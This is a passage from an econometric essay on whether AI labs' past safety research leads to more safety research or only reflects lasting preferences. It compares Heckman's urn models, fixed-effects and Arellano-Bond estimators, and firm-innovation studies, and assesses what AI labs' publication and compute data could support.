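The car study had 68,240 rows of data. Five AI companies over the six full years from 2020 to 2025 would give 30. The equation above has five constants for the labs, five for the years (the sixth year is the baseline) and five elasticities, so we would have to estimate 15 numbers from 30 rows, before adding any controls. The estimate would probably be too imprecise to rule out anything from no feedback to strong feedback, and it could err in either direction. Short panels also create a separate bias, even when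 every count is correct.

Adding the six universities would bring the total to 66 rows. This would help, though a university department doesn't choose between safety research and a commercial product the way a company does. Smaller companies could add more rows, but many would have no safety papers in most years.

Differences in how labs describe similar work can also distort these counts, because all of them rely on language models to sort papers from a title or an abstract. Suppose two labs each publish twenty similar papers a year on human feedback, but one presents them as alignment research and the other as ways to make models follow instructions better. The language model might class sixteen of the first lab's papers as safety work and only four of the second's, year after year. The first lab would then appear to have a lasting preference for safety research, even though the labs differ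 only in how they describe their work.

In a regression without fixed effects, this error would also inflate the feedback estimate, just as a real preference would. Fixed effects remove that bias as long as the error stays in proportion, but the false preference remains in the lab's constant. Comparing those constants would therefore overstate how much labs differ in their commitment to safety. If a lab changed its vocabulary halfway through, this would push the feedback estimate upward again, much as a change in publication policy would. Errors that vary randomly from year to year add noise to the measured stock and generally push its coefficient toward zero.

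Checking for this would take little effort. Someone could hide the author names and affiliations on a few hundred papers, sort the papers by hand from the full text, and see whether the language model's error rate differs between labs. The published conference count includes the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so part of the material is already available.

### Staff and computing power as alternatives

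Papers measure what a lab produces and makes public. Staff and computing power measure what it puts in, including for work it keeps secret, so they avoid some of the problems above. They also measure a slightly different kind of feedback, because they detect it only if past safety work leads the lab to hire more safety researchers or give them more computing power. If Lab A, in the example at the start, produced its eleventh paper with the same staff and computers, these measures would show no feedback. Ideally one would have both kinds of measure.

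Labs disclose very little about their safety or capability stocks. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A search limited to Anthropic found no figure for how many of them work on safety. The draft of the filing also didn't disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

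Slightly more data is available on computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years, but that pledge doesn't show how much it actually used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives usage figures for one week of July 2026. Safety took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development that week, and about 12 percent within the part of that research driven by AI itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers these figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

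Computing power therefore probably understates the share of effort that goes to safety, while published papers probably overstate it. For a lab with both figures, the true share may well lie between them. That range would help describe the lab but not estimate feedback, which requires figures for many years. A single week's figure could also be unrepresentative if a large training run started or finished that week.

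Even in a long data series, safety's share of computing spending would be a better measure of research direction than the amount, because the amount can rise with total spending. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If safety had taken a constant 6 percent of this, spending on safety computing would have risen about fivefold with no change in direction.

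Better data may come from proposals to slow AI development by limiting the computing power that labs devote to capability work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every task their chips perform and disclose the totals by use. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be as large as all the computing power Anthropic reports using for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that cloud providers can already tell training from everyday use of a model, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

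For now, papers are the only measure with enough history to build a stock from. I would use them for the main estimate, with dual-use work in its own category, and add inputs as a check if labs start reporting them every year. A series that began in 2026 would have only five yearly figures by 2030.

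## Feedback and lasting preference as rival explanations

Even a long and accurate count of a lab's safety papers would not show whether the lab keeps writing them because of feedback or a lasting preference. In Heckman's account, feedback occurs when past experience changes someone's "preferences, prices, or constraints". If the experience changed nothing and only reveals lasting differences between people, he calls the resulting pattern spurious state dependence.

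### Heckman's urns

Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. In an AI version, each lab draws one ball a year from its own urn and does a safety project if the ball is red or a capability project if it is black.

Lasting preference corresponds to urns whose contents differ from lab to lab and never change. Each lab puts its ball back after the draw. A lab that has often drawn red probably has a lot of red balls, so its past draws help predict its next one even though they don't change the urn. Under feedback, all the labs start with the same mix, and a lab that draws red adds more red balls. Heckman also describes urns whose contents drift. After each draw, somebody replaces some of the balls at random, whatever colour was drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw affects any other.

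In one special case, no record of draws, however long, can separate feedback from lasting preference. Suppose each urn starts with one red and one black ball, and every draw adds another ball of the same colour. This means capability projects make later capability work easier by as much as safety projects do for safety work. After a red draw the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is two-thirds. Suppose instead that the urns never change, and that their proportions of red balls range evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The chance of red after red is again two-thirds, because labs that drew red first tend to have more red balls. Every longer sequence of draws also has the same probability in both cases. Heckman notes this equivalence and adds that enough data can separate the two explanations if a red draw adds a different number of balls from a black one.

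A donor could distinguish between the two explanations by paying labs to do one safety project that they would not otherwise have done. This would raise the chance of a safety project the next year from a half to two-thirds in the urns with feedback, but would not change it in the fixed urns.

### Two labs with fixed shares

Two more imaginary labs show what happens when we run a regression on such records. Lab C gives 60 percent of its work to safety on average, and Lab D gives 10 percent. Each year a coin toss puts each lab's share five percentage points above or below its average, and one year's share has no effect on the next.

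| Year | Lab C's safety share | Lab D's safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 5% |
| 2 | 65% | 15% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |
| 4 | 55% | 5% |
| 5 | 65% | 5% |

If we pool the two labs and predict each year's share from the year before, the regression coefficient is 0.96, so ten percentage points more safety work in one year goes with 9.6 points more in the next. But this only reflects the difference between the labs. At Lab C, years at 65 percent are followed once by 65 and once by 55, and so are years at 55 percent, so the following year averages 60 either way. At Lab D it averages 10 either way. If we give each lab its own constant, the coefficient is zero. It is exactly zero because the coin tosses in the table balance, which would rarely happen in five years of real data.

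Suppose each lab's share also depends on feedback, so that it equals a constant plus half of its share the year before, plus or minus the same five points. Constants of 30 for Lab C and 5 for Lab D keep their long-run averages at 60 and 10 percent. In a long record, the coefficient with separate constants rises from zero to 0.5, but the pooled coefficient rises only from 0.96 to 0.97, so the pooled figure alone would barely reveal the feedback.

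The difference between feedback and lasting preference matters to a funder because it changes how much a grant achieves. Suppose a grant raises Lab C's safety share by 20 points for one year. With feedback, the share averages 70 percent the next year, then 65, then 62.5, instead of returning at once to 60 as it would with lasting preference alone. The gains after the grant year eventually add up to another 20 points, as much as the gain in the grant year.

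Feedback also widens the gap between the labs. Their constants differ by 25 points, and feedback doubles this to the 50 points an observer sees, so a large difference in safety work can come from a smaller difference in commitment.

In Heckman's own data on 198 married women aged 45 to 59, ignoring lasting differences between the women exaggerated the effect of recent work experience on employment about tenfold. His estimate was 1.46 when he ignored these differences and 0.136 when he allowed for them. Roughly 80 percent of the women worked in all three years he studied or in none, which left few changes in employment from which to estimate the effect. Among women aged 30 to 44, he found little sign that recent experience affected employment.

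In other data, feedback remains important after such corrections. Kaiser and Kongsted (2004), in *True Versus Spurious State Dependence in Firm Performance*, studied exports by West German manufacturers. About 98 percent of exporters were still exporting a year later, and about 90 percent of non-exporters were still not exporting. They found that having exported made later exports more likely even after they allowed for permanent differences between firms, and that those differences mattered less than earlier studies had suggested. They concluded that a temporary policy that gets a firm to start exporting is likely to have a lasting effect.

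Huergo and Moreno (2010), in *Does history matter for the relationship between R&D, Innovation and Productivity?*, found feedback in research among 1,072 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2005. Firms that had done research were more likely to do it again, and firms that had innovated were more likely to innovate again. But this finding concerns whether firms do research, not how they divide it, so it is not evidence of path dependence in research direction.

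### How safety work could lead to more safety work

Huergo and Moreno list several reasons research might lead to more research, including set-up costs that a firm can't recover, success that makes further success easier, and returns that grow with experience. These could take more specific forms at AI labs.

Reusable tools and data are the simplest source of feedback. A lab that has built a test for deceptive behaviour can run it on its next model with little extra work. Project records could show which later projects used the test, and whether they took less time than similar projects that started from nothing. Researchers could also check whether other labs produce similar work after a lab makes such a test public. If they do, lack of the test was probably what had held them back. If only the original lab continues, something other than the test probably sustains its work.

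Trained staff should finish a second project faster than newcomers with the same general experience. If this matters more than tools, output should drop when a team breaks up, even though its code is still there. Heckman describes an urn that behaves this way. Each red draw in a row adds red balls, but the first black draw removes everything the run has added. A lab like this would lose its whole advantage if it stopped safety work for a year. (Researchers may also take the advantage with them to a new employer.)

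A lab's reputation for safety work could attract recruits who want to do more of it. The number of people hired is a poor test of this effect, because a lab with a lasting preference for safety research will also advertise more safety jobs. Applications per advertised job would be a better test, and the evidence for feedback would be stronger if they rose after a well-known paper came out and applicants mentioned that paper.

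Existing teams can also defend their budgets. The best time to look for this is when a team might be expected to shrink, such as when the company cuts spending or a new head of research has other priorities. If older safety teams then lose a smaller share of their budgets than newer teams with equally useful projects, their past size may be protecting them. However, it would be hard to judge which projects are equally useful, and older teams may keep more of their budgets because they are better.

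Some safety work becomes part of a product. A filter that blocks harmful requests needs updates when the model changes or when people find ways around it, so the lab has to keep staff who understand it. If the lab keeps these staff because of the product, their number should fall when it withdraws the product. Much of this work would be maintenance and not appear in a count of papers.

Past work can also discourage new work. A lab may have already solved the easier problems, or its managers may decide that safety has had enough attention. An estimate of feedback gives only the net effect, but researchers can sometimes separate its parts. Heckman tentatively estimated that higher wages accounted for about 49 percent of the effect of work experience on later employment in his data. Researchers could do the same for labs by measuring how much past projects added to staff or tools, and then how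 much the extra staff or tools added to later output.

### Anthropic's interpretability research

Labs keep most of these records private, but published papers give some information about tools and staff. Anthropic's papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, span several years.

Dictionary learning breaks a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of simpler parts called features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to find these features. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method that replaces parts of a model with a more understandable substitute and graphs the steps that lead to an answer. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the method as an extension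 of the previous year's work on features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study one of Anthropic's commercial models. In May 2025, the company released tools that let outsiders make such graphs for other models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led that project, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

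The next step in the sequence came in July 2026, when Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* (2026) to announce a new paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later. It does this by measuring how small changes in that state affect the model's output, averaged over a thousand texts.

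Some of the earlier work clearly helped. Seven of the 16 authors had also worked on the 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, and the acknowledgements thank five others from that study. Two of the seven, Thompson and Abrahams, trained the sparse autoencoders and similar networks that several of the new experiments needed. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used features from dictionary learning to check that the model's next layer amplifies the directions their lens finds more than it amplifies other directions. We would expect this if reusable tools and trained staff produce feedback.

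The main method depends less on this earlier work. Gurnee and colleagues trace it to the logit lens and the tuned lens, two older ways of turning a model's internal states into words, and to work by Hernandez and colleagues on averaging the effects of small changes. The method doesn't need a dictionary of features, which they describe as expensive to train. In their tests, it beat both older lenses with as few as ten texts. Piotrowski, one of the two people who wrote the first version of the code, was not an author of the 2025 study. A team with access to a large model but no dictionaries of its own could probably have developed the lens, though some of the supporting experiments would have been harder.

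A lasting preference explains the sequence just as well. If Anthropic wanted interpretability research every year, it would keep funding a team, and the team would use the tools it had. The reuse shows that old projects made parts of the new one easier, but not that Anthropic would otherwise have done less interpretability research. Without the dictionaries, the team might have run fewer checks and published much the same paper. Even if the old work led to more interpretability research, that research might have replaced other safety work instead of capability work, in which case the lab's research direction would not have changed.

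Choosing a research sequence to study because it continued also makes feedback seem stronger than it is. A fairer test would start with several interpretability projects from 2024, including some that led to no further work, and follow all of the teams.

### Preferences that change

A fixed effect can't account for a change in a lab's priorities, such as one caused by a new head of research or a stronger competitor, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose a lab gives 60 percent of its work to safety for five years under one head and 40 percent for five years under the next, with no feedback or random variation. The year after a 60 percent year averages 56 percent, because one of the five is followed by the drop to 40. The year after a 40 percent year is always 40 percent. A regression with a separate constant for the lab would therefore give a feedback coefficient of 0.8, when the true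 value is zero.

Heckman found this kind of drift in his data. The unmeasured traits that affected whether older women worked had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, so they weren't permanent. Assuming that the traits faded at a constant rate almost doubled the estimated effect of recent work experience.

For labs, the dates of leadership changes would help distinguish feedback from lasting preference. A new head can change priorities within weeks, while tools and skills build up over years, so an abrupt change in newly approved projects suggests that the new head caused it. Published papers are less useful because hiring and research take time, so a sudden change in priorities can look gradual in the publication record. Competition is harder to date, and the year constants don't remove its effect when a rival's new model worries one lab much more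 than another.

Outside events that last several years cause similar problems. Suppose a lab with no feedback publishes ten safety papers a year, then gets a three-year grant that funds ten more each year. With the usual 20 percent depreciation, its safety stock rises from 50 to 60, then 68, then 74.4. Data ending in the third year would suggest feedback, because output is high in the second and third years, when the stock is also high. In the fourth year the lab starts with its largest stock yet but publishes only ten papers, which is strong evidence against feedback. A panel of labs should therefore include the start and end dates of grants and contracts.

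### Preferences that past work created

Suppose a lab with little interest in safety takes a two-year grant for safety research and hires five researchers to do it. They care about safety, they stay when the grant ends, and they persuade their managers to keep funding them. The lab now has a preference for safety that it didn't have before.

By Heckman's definition this is feedback, because he counts changed preferences among the real effects of experience. But his statistical method could miss it. The method assumes that unmeasured traits affect people's choices but that past choices don't affect those traits, and he says his study cannot test this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, some of what looks like a lasting trait may be feedback. A fixed effect has the same weakness when the preference forms before the data begin. A lab that became committed to safety through its first two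 years of research would look as if it had always been committed.

A funder should count this as feedback, because the funder cares how much safety work the lab does after the grant compared with what it would have done without one. That comparison is the same whether the later work comes from better tools or from staff who argue for it.

The later safety work would still be a result of the first grant even if the new preference came from the five people and had little to do with their research. But the source of the preference matters for designing the next grant. If it comes from the people, the funder could have paid the lab to hire them without asking for any papers, and funders who call this feedback might spend money on research output when they should spend it on hiring. The preference may also disappear if the five leave, and a reorganisation can remove five people more easily than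 it can eliminate a useful data set. These are good reasons to record the effects of tools and staff separately.

The stronger objection is that the preference may have come first. A lab whose managers were already becoming more interested in safety would be more likely to accept the grant and to hire people who cared about safety. Such a lab would have moved toward safety without the grant, so the funder should count only the work it paid for. Hiring dates can't distinguish the two explanations, because the same people would have joined in the same order either way. Minutes of budget meetings from before the grant might show whether the managers had already planned to expand safety work.

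Funders can also create a preference without any feedback from research. If a grant requires the lab to write safety into its charter, the lab may do more safety work for years, and the funder can fairly take credit. But the charter would have the same effect if the grant's research had failed completely.

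## Estimators that try to remove lasting preferences

A lab's earlier output reflects its lasting preference as well as any feedback. An estimator, the rule for calculating feedback from the data, has to remove the effect of the preference without removing the feedback. The two simplest estimators both fail to do this. One overestimates feedback and the other underestimates it.

### Why the two simple regressions miss

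A pooled regression on Labs C and D produced a coefficient of 0.96 on last year's share, although neither lab had any feedback. The coefficient reflected the lasting difference between the labs, and more years of data would not correct this.

A separate constant for each lab solves that problem but creates a new one when the record is short. Suppose there are only three years of data for Lab C, and a coin toss sets its share each year at 55 or 65 percent. If the share rises from 55 to 65 between the first year and the second, it either stays at 65 in the third or drops back to 55, so the average change is a fall of five points. After a fall from 65 to 55, the average change is a rise of five points. If the first two years are equal, they contain no information about feedback. Over many labs of this kind, a regression with separate constants therefore gives a coefficient of −0.5, as if ten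 extra points of safety work in one year led to five fewer in the next, even though the true effect is zero.

The error arises because the regression estimates each constant from the same few years it is meant to explain. One unusually good year raises the lab's average, so the years around it look poor by comparison. In a record of thirty years, a single good year would hardly change the average.

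Nickell worked out the size of this error in 1981 for linear regressions that predict each year's value from the year before. If r is the true coefficient and T is the number of years that have a previous year in the data, the error is roughly:

−(1 + r)/(T − 1)

For r = 0.5 and T = 8, the approximate error is −1.5/7, or about −0.21, so the regression estimate of feedback would be about 0.29 instead of 0.5. With twenty years of data, the error would be only −0.08. The approximation is poor for very short records (in the three-year example it gives −1 when the actual error is −0.5), but its sign is right. The error shrinks only with more years of data, not with more labs.

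Nickell's formula doesn't apply exactly to the car study, because the study's equation is not linear and its knowledge stock combines many past years instead of just the last one. The same problem still arises, though, because a surprisingly good year affects both the firm's constant and its later stock.

Since one method overstates feedback and the other understates it, the true effect should lie between their estimates. *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python*, an online tutorial, recommends using the two estimates as bounds. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020) studies shoppers who keep buying the same brand, and similarly uses common but biased methods to bound the effect of past purchases.

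For labs, the bracket could be too wide to be useful. If Labs C and D had feedback of 0.5 and eight usable years each, it would run from about 0.29 to 0.97. The bracket also relies on preferences staying constant. In the earlier example of a lab that changed its head of research after five years, even the regression with a separate constant gave 0.8 when the true value was zero, so both ends of a bracket can be too high.

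### Three estimates from the same car patents

Aghion and colleagues compared three ways of handling fixed effects in a count model, and the results show how much the choice matters.

Hausman, Hall and Griliches published the oldest of the three estimators in 1984. It takes each firm's total number of patents over the period as given and uses only how that total is spread over the years. The firm's constant multiplies every year's expected number by the same factor, so it affects the total but not the spread, and it drops out. Firms with a total of zero also drop out because they have no patents to spread over the years. In the car data, excluding them leaves 1,121 of the 3,412 patent holders for clean patents and 2,115 for dirty ones.

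This method requires *strict exogeneity*, which means that a surprise in one year must be unrelated to the explanatory variables in every other year, including later ones. Fuel prices probably meet this condition, because one firm's lucky invention doesn't change fuel taxes. But a firm's own patent stock can't, because an unexpected patent in 1995 is part of the stock from then on. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suspect that it distorts their results. This method gives an elasticity of dirty patents with respect to the fuel price of −2.496, which they consider unreasonably large, while their preferred method gives −0.551.

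In the 1990s, Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen proposed getting around this by using a firm's average output before the study period, the *pre-sample mean*, as a stand-in for its constant. Nothing that happens during the study can affect that average, so strict exogeneity is no longer necessary. But the method needs a long earlier record that reflects the trait that matters later. Clean patents were rare before 1986, so a firm's average up to then is a poor guide to how much it would favour clean research in 2000. The regression attributes whatever part of the preference the average misses to the stock, much as a pooled regression would.

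Aghion and colleagues prefer their own variant, a *control function*. Alongside the main equation, they estimate a second one that works out each firm's constant from its later patents instead of its earlier ones. This suits a field where most of the patents come late. The method still assumes that unexplained ups and downs in a firm's patenting are unrelated to its stocks, and a gradual change in priorities would violate that. Later patents also reflect any feedback from earlier ones, and if the estimated constant includes some of this feedback, the estimate of path dependence will be too low.

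The table shows the elasticity of each kind of patent with respect to the firm's own stock of the same kind.

| Patents and sample | Control function | Hausman, Hall and Griliches | Pre-sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all firms, 1986–2005 | 0.293 | 0.426 | 0.883 |
| Clean, firms with a car patent before 1986 | 0.322 | 0.403 | 0.836 |
| Clean, 1991–2005 only | 0.349 | 0.271 | 0.921 |
| Dirty, all firms, 1986–2005 | 0.539 | 0.649 | 1.067 |
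| Dirty, firms with a car patent before 1986 | 0.522 | 0.468 | 1.041 |
| Dirty, 1991–2005 only | 0.519 | 0.492 | 1.139 |

In the two rows for all firms, every method includes the same controls for subsidies and emission rules, so the control function's figures are slightly below the baseline figures of 0.306 and 0.557.

For clean patents, the pre-sample mean gives an elasticity three times as high as the control function does. In the opening example, Lab A had a stock of 60 instead of 50 after its grant. That larger stock would raise its output the next year from ten papers to about 10.5 with the lowest of the three elasticities and about 11.7 with the highest.

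The second row supports Aghion and colleagues' suspicion that the pre-sample method doesn't remove all of the fixed effects. If the method failed only because many firms had no patent history, the elasticity should fall a lot when the sample is limited to firms that had one, but it falls only from 0.883 to 0.836. A firm could qualify for that sample with engine patents alone, so many of these firms probably still had no clean patents before 1986.

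Choosing between the other two methods is harder. The Hausman method gives higher elasticities than the control function for all firms and lower ones when the data start in 1991. Its clean estimate falls from 0.426 to 0.271 as the period shrinks from twenty years to fifteen. A shorter record should lower the estimate, but by Nickell's formula the drop should be only about 0.03, so most of the change must come from something else, perhaps from which firms remain in the sample. The control function's estimates are much steadier, and it fits the data best. Neither the steadiness nor the fit proves that it has separated feedback from preference, since two explanations can fit the same record equally well, as Heckman's urns show.

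All three methods show path dependence, but they give different estimates of its size. In the regressions for all firms, each method reproduces the baseline pattern, in which a firm's clean or dirty stock mainly raises patents of the same kind. Aghion and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression with a constant for each firm to predict the difference between the logarithms of its clean and dirty patents, after adding one to each count. A larger stock of either kind shifted this difference toward patents of that kind, even with a separate constant for every country in every year.

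### Repairing the fixed-effects estimate

In 1991, Arellano and Bond proposed another approach and tried it on employment in British companies. It first takes the change from one year to the next, which removes each firm's constant because the constant is the same in both years.

This alone isn't enough, because a surprisingly good year makes the change into that year larger and the change out of it smaller, which produces the same false reversal as in the coin-toss example. Arellano and Bond therefore use values from two or more years back as *instruments*, variables that help predict last year's change but are unrelated to the surprises since then.

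Suppose Lab C's share is 70 percent in some year, ten points above its long-run average of 60. If feedback is 0.5, the share will average 65 percent a year later and 62.5 percent the year after that. The second change (−2.5 points) divided by the first (−5 points) is 0.5, which correctly recovers the feedback. If there is no feedback, the share will average 60 percent in both later years. The changes are then −10 points and zero, so the ratio is zero, which is also correct. In practice the method combines many such comparisons across labs and years.

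The method is unreliable when feedback is very strong, which is also when a temporary push matters most. With feedback of 0.95, Lab C's share would go from 70 to 69.5 and then to about 69.0 percent. Ordinary noise would be much larger than either change, so the ratio of the two could take almost any value.

The method also assumes that surprises in different years are unrelated. Tests of this assumption would probably detect a publication delay that moved papers from one year into the next, but they can't detect every kind of drift. Suppose Lab C has no feedback, and its head of research becomes unusually enthusiastic about safety, with half of the extra enthusiasm fading each year. The share again goes from 70 to 65 to 62.5 percent, as it would with feedback of 0.5. The method would estimate feedback of 0.5, and the tests would not detect the error. A longer record or different lags would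 not help, because the two processes produce identical data.

Crépon and Duguet (1997) applied a count-model version to French companies' applications to the European Patent Office from 1984 to 1989. According to *The Dynamics of the Innovation Process in Dutch Manufacturing* (Raymond, Mohnen and colleagues, 2005), Crépon and Duguet found that past patents had a very strong effect on current ones among firms that did research, while most other patent studies found little persistence.

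Another correction needs no instruments and instead splits the record in half. Halving the record roughly doubles the error in the fixed-effects estimate, so doubling the full-record estimate and subtracting the half-record estimate removes most of the error. With true feedback of 0.5, the full version of Nickell's formula implies an estimate of about 0.295 from eight usable years and 0.089 from four. Twice the first minus the second is 0.501. But the correction increases random error, and it works only if both halves of the record follow the same process. Safety research has grown so fast that the two halves of any record for AI labs are likely to differ a great deal.

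### The first year on record

Many studies measure only whether a firm innovates in a given year, and fixed effects are especially awkward with such yes-or-no data. Raymond and colleagues (2005) explain that the standard version drops every firm that always or never innovates, because a constant for that firm can explain its record perfectly. The estimate then depends entirely on firms that switch between innovating and not innovating.

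The usual alternative is a *random effects* model, which assumes that firms' lasting traits follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width rather than a constant for each firm. This avoids Nickell's error and keeps all the firms, but it requires an assumption about the first year in the data.

Suppose the data on labs start in 2020. A lab that was already doing safety work then is more likely than others to have a lasting preference for it. It may also have benefited from earlier feedback that nobody recorded. A simple random effects model assumes that the lab's status in 2020 is unrelated to its preference, so the estimated effect of feedback includes some of the effect of the preference. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem.

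Wooldridge's 2005 solution lets the centre of the bell curve depend on the first outcome. Labs that did safety work in 2020 have one average preference and labs that did none have another, and these averages can also vary with characteristics such as size. The model then estimates feedback from how labs with the same starting point later diverge. Heckman had earlier suggested writing a separate equation for the first year. Raymond and colleagues note that Heckman's method performs well in simulations and that Wooldridge's is easier to compute.

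Wooldridge's method still fails if the traits don't follow the assumed distribution. This could easily happen with AI labs, because a few exist mainly to do safety research and many others do almost none, which would give the true distribution two peaks. The method also requires the other characteristics to be strictly exogenous, which size is not if safety work helps a lab grow.

### Studies of whether firms keep innovating

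Researchers have used these methods on survey data on whether firms innovate. In the 2005 working paper *Persistence of Innovation*, Peters followed 437 German manufacturers from 1994 to 2002 and 282 service firms from 1996 to 2002. She counted a firm as an innovator in any year it spent money on innovation, which includes training, new equipment and product launches as well as research.

Manufacturers that innovated in one year were 74 percentage points more likely to innovate in the next than those that hadn't. Using Wooldridge's method, Peters estimated that feedback accounts for 36 of these points for a firm with average traits, or 23 points averaged over all firms. The second figure is lower because many firms are almost certain to innovate, or almost certain not to, whatever they did last year. For service firms the gap was 54 points, and the corresponding estimates for feedback were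 13 and 8 points.

Feedback explains between a third and a half of the persistence in manufacturing and about 15 to 25 percent in services, depending on the calculation. The main estimate for manufacturers stayed between 33 and 36 points as she added characteristics such as size, exports and training. This is somewhat reassuring, because several of those characteristics probably aren't strictly exogenous.

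Peters also found that feedback was much stronger for research than for other kinds of innovation. Among manufacturers, having done research the year before raised the chance of doing it again by about 50 percentage points, while for firms that innovated without research the effect was only 7 points. Innovators with public funding were more likely to continue than those without it, by about 17 points in manufacturing. But a grant that lasts several years would produce the same pattern without any feedback.

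The first results from Dutch data were different. *Persistence of Innovation in Dutch Manufacturing* (Raymond, Mohnen and colleagues, 2006) used three surveys of 861 manufacturers covering 1994 to 2000. About 79 percent of the firms that had introduced a new or improved product or process in one survey period did so again in the next, compared with about 36 percent of those that hadn't.

In a model without lasting differences between firms, the coefficient on past innovation was 0.955. Adding random effects alone reduced it only to 0.928. When Raymond and colleagues also applied Wooldridge's treatment of the first outcome, it fell to 0.294 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These coefficients are comparable with one another but are not percentage points. Nearly all of the correction came from the treatment of the first outcome, so random effects can be misleading without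 it.

However, the result is weak evidence that feedback is absent. The standard error was 0.187, so the data are also compatible with a coefficient of 0.6. Three surveys give only two outcomes to predict for each firm, and for the first of these, the "past outcome" and the "first outcome" are the same. Raymond and colleagues warn that the short panel may partly explain the result. Feedback remained significant when they looked at whether firms did research instead of whether firms introduced something new.

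The published version of the study, *Persistence of Innovation in Dutch Manufacturing* (Raymond, Mohnen and colleagues, 2010), added a fourth survey and changed the conclusion. It reports feedback in high-tech industries and only spurious persistence in low-tech ones. AI labs are closer to the high-tech industries, but part of the finding reversed after one more survey, which is a reason to be cautious about results from short panels.

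Arroyabe and Schumann (2022), in *On the Estimation of True State Dependence in the Persistence of Innovation*, replaced random effects with newer methods that allow true fixed effects in models of yes-or-no outcomes. They found that feedback explains about half of the persistence in innovation, compared with 70 to 100 percent under random effects. They conclude that programmes which only encourage firms to innovate for the first time are useful but may have no long-term effect.

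Their random-effects figure is well above the one Peters obtained with the same general approach, so the share due to feedback evidently depends on the data and the calculation as well as the estimator. Fixed effects also don't always give the lower estimate. Kaiser and Kongsted's study of German exporters found that a newer random-effects method gave a much larger estimate of feedback than the method used in earlier studies, and a fixed-effects estimator supported the larger figure.

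Like the Spanish study described earlier, all of these studies measure whether firms innovate, not in which direction. A car maker that moved all of its research from engines to batteries would count as a persistent innovator throughout. The studies therefore don't estimate how past safety work affects a lab's later choice between safety and capability work.

### What AI labs' records could support

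The five large companies with usable publication data each have six full years of it, from 2020 to 2025. The first year has no earlier year to predict it from, which leaves five usable years per lab, or 25 rows in total. If true feedback were 0.5, a linear regression with fixed effects would give an estimate of only about 0.13 according to Nickell's approximation, or 0.17 according to his full formula. Even in ideal conditions, the standard error would be about 0.17, so the likely estimate would be hard to tell from zero even though feedback was strong. Quarterly figures would add rows but no extra years, and because each quarter depends heavily on the one before, the added rows would contain much less information than independent ones.

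The more elaborate methods run into their own difficulties with these labs:

| Method | Main difficulty with AI labs |
|---|---|
| Hausman, Hall and Griliches | The safety stock consists of past papers, so strict exogeneity fails, and labs without any safety papers drop out |
| Pre-sample mean | Young labs have no earlier record, and hardly anyone published safety papers before 2019 |
| Control function | Most safety papers are from the last two or three years, so few later years are available to work out each lab's constant |
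| Arellano and Bond | The usual set of instruments for six years of data has ten members, more than the number of labs |
| Wooldridge | Five labs can't show what distribution their preferences follow, and large labs do some safety work every year |

The pre-sample mean cannot distinguish Anthropic from a company that has never been interested in safety. Anthropic's publications start in 2021, so its average before 2020 is also zero. One could treat the first few years of a lab's output as the pre-sample period, but that would use up much of an already short panel.

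Having too many instruments is also a serious problem. With ten instruments and only five labs, the instruments can reproduce last year's changes almost perfectly, including the random shocks. The estimate then moves back toward the biased one that the method was meant to replace.

A lab's youth does help with initial conditions. A lab on record since its founding has no unrecorded earlier work, so its stock starts at zero. The founders may still bring tools and experience from a previous employer, which would be a reason to give the lab a starting stock based on their earlier papers.

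A defensible study would need many more organisations. The best source is probably the count of papers at the three main conferences, which covers universities and smaller companies as well as the large labs. Extending the search for affiliations beyond the safety papers would allow the sample to include every organisation with, say, at least ten papers a year, whether or not any concern safety. Choosing only organisations known for safety work would leave out most of those that tried it once and stopped.

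The outcome should be the number of safety papers relative to all of the organisation's papers, which corrects for growth and for some changes in publication policy. For the main estimate, the count version of Arellano and Bond's method seems the most suitable, because it needs neither data from before the panel nor strict exogeneity. It should use only values from two and three years back as instruments, to keep their number small. The pooled and fixed-effects estimates should appear next to the main estimate. If the main estimate fell outside their range, that would suggest weak instruments or some other fault.

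Wooldridge's method would be a reasonable second choice for smaller organisations, many of which publish safety papers only in some years. It would test whether an organisation that published at least one safety paper is more likely to do so again. Repeating the estimate assuming a two-peaked distribution of lasting preferences, instead of a bell curve, would show how much the result depends on that assumption.

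Even a good estimate from such a sample would mostly describe universities, which may behave differently from companies with products to sell. The researchers should estimate feedback separately for companies, even if the result is imprecise. They should also repeat the analysis leaving out each of the largest labs in turn, because in a count model a lab with a hundred papers can outweigh dozens of small groups. No estimator on this list would yet give a reliable figure for the five large labs alone.

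## Testing for feedback with temporary outside shocks

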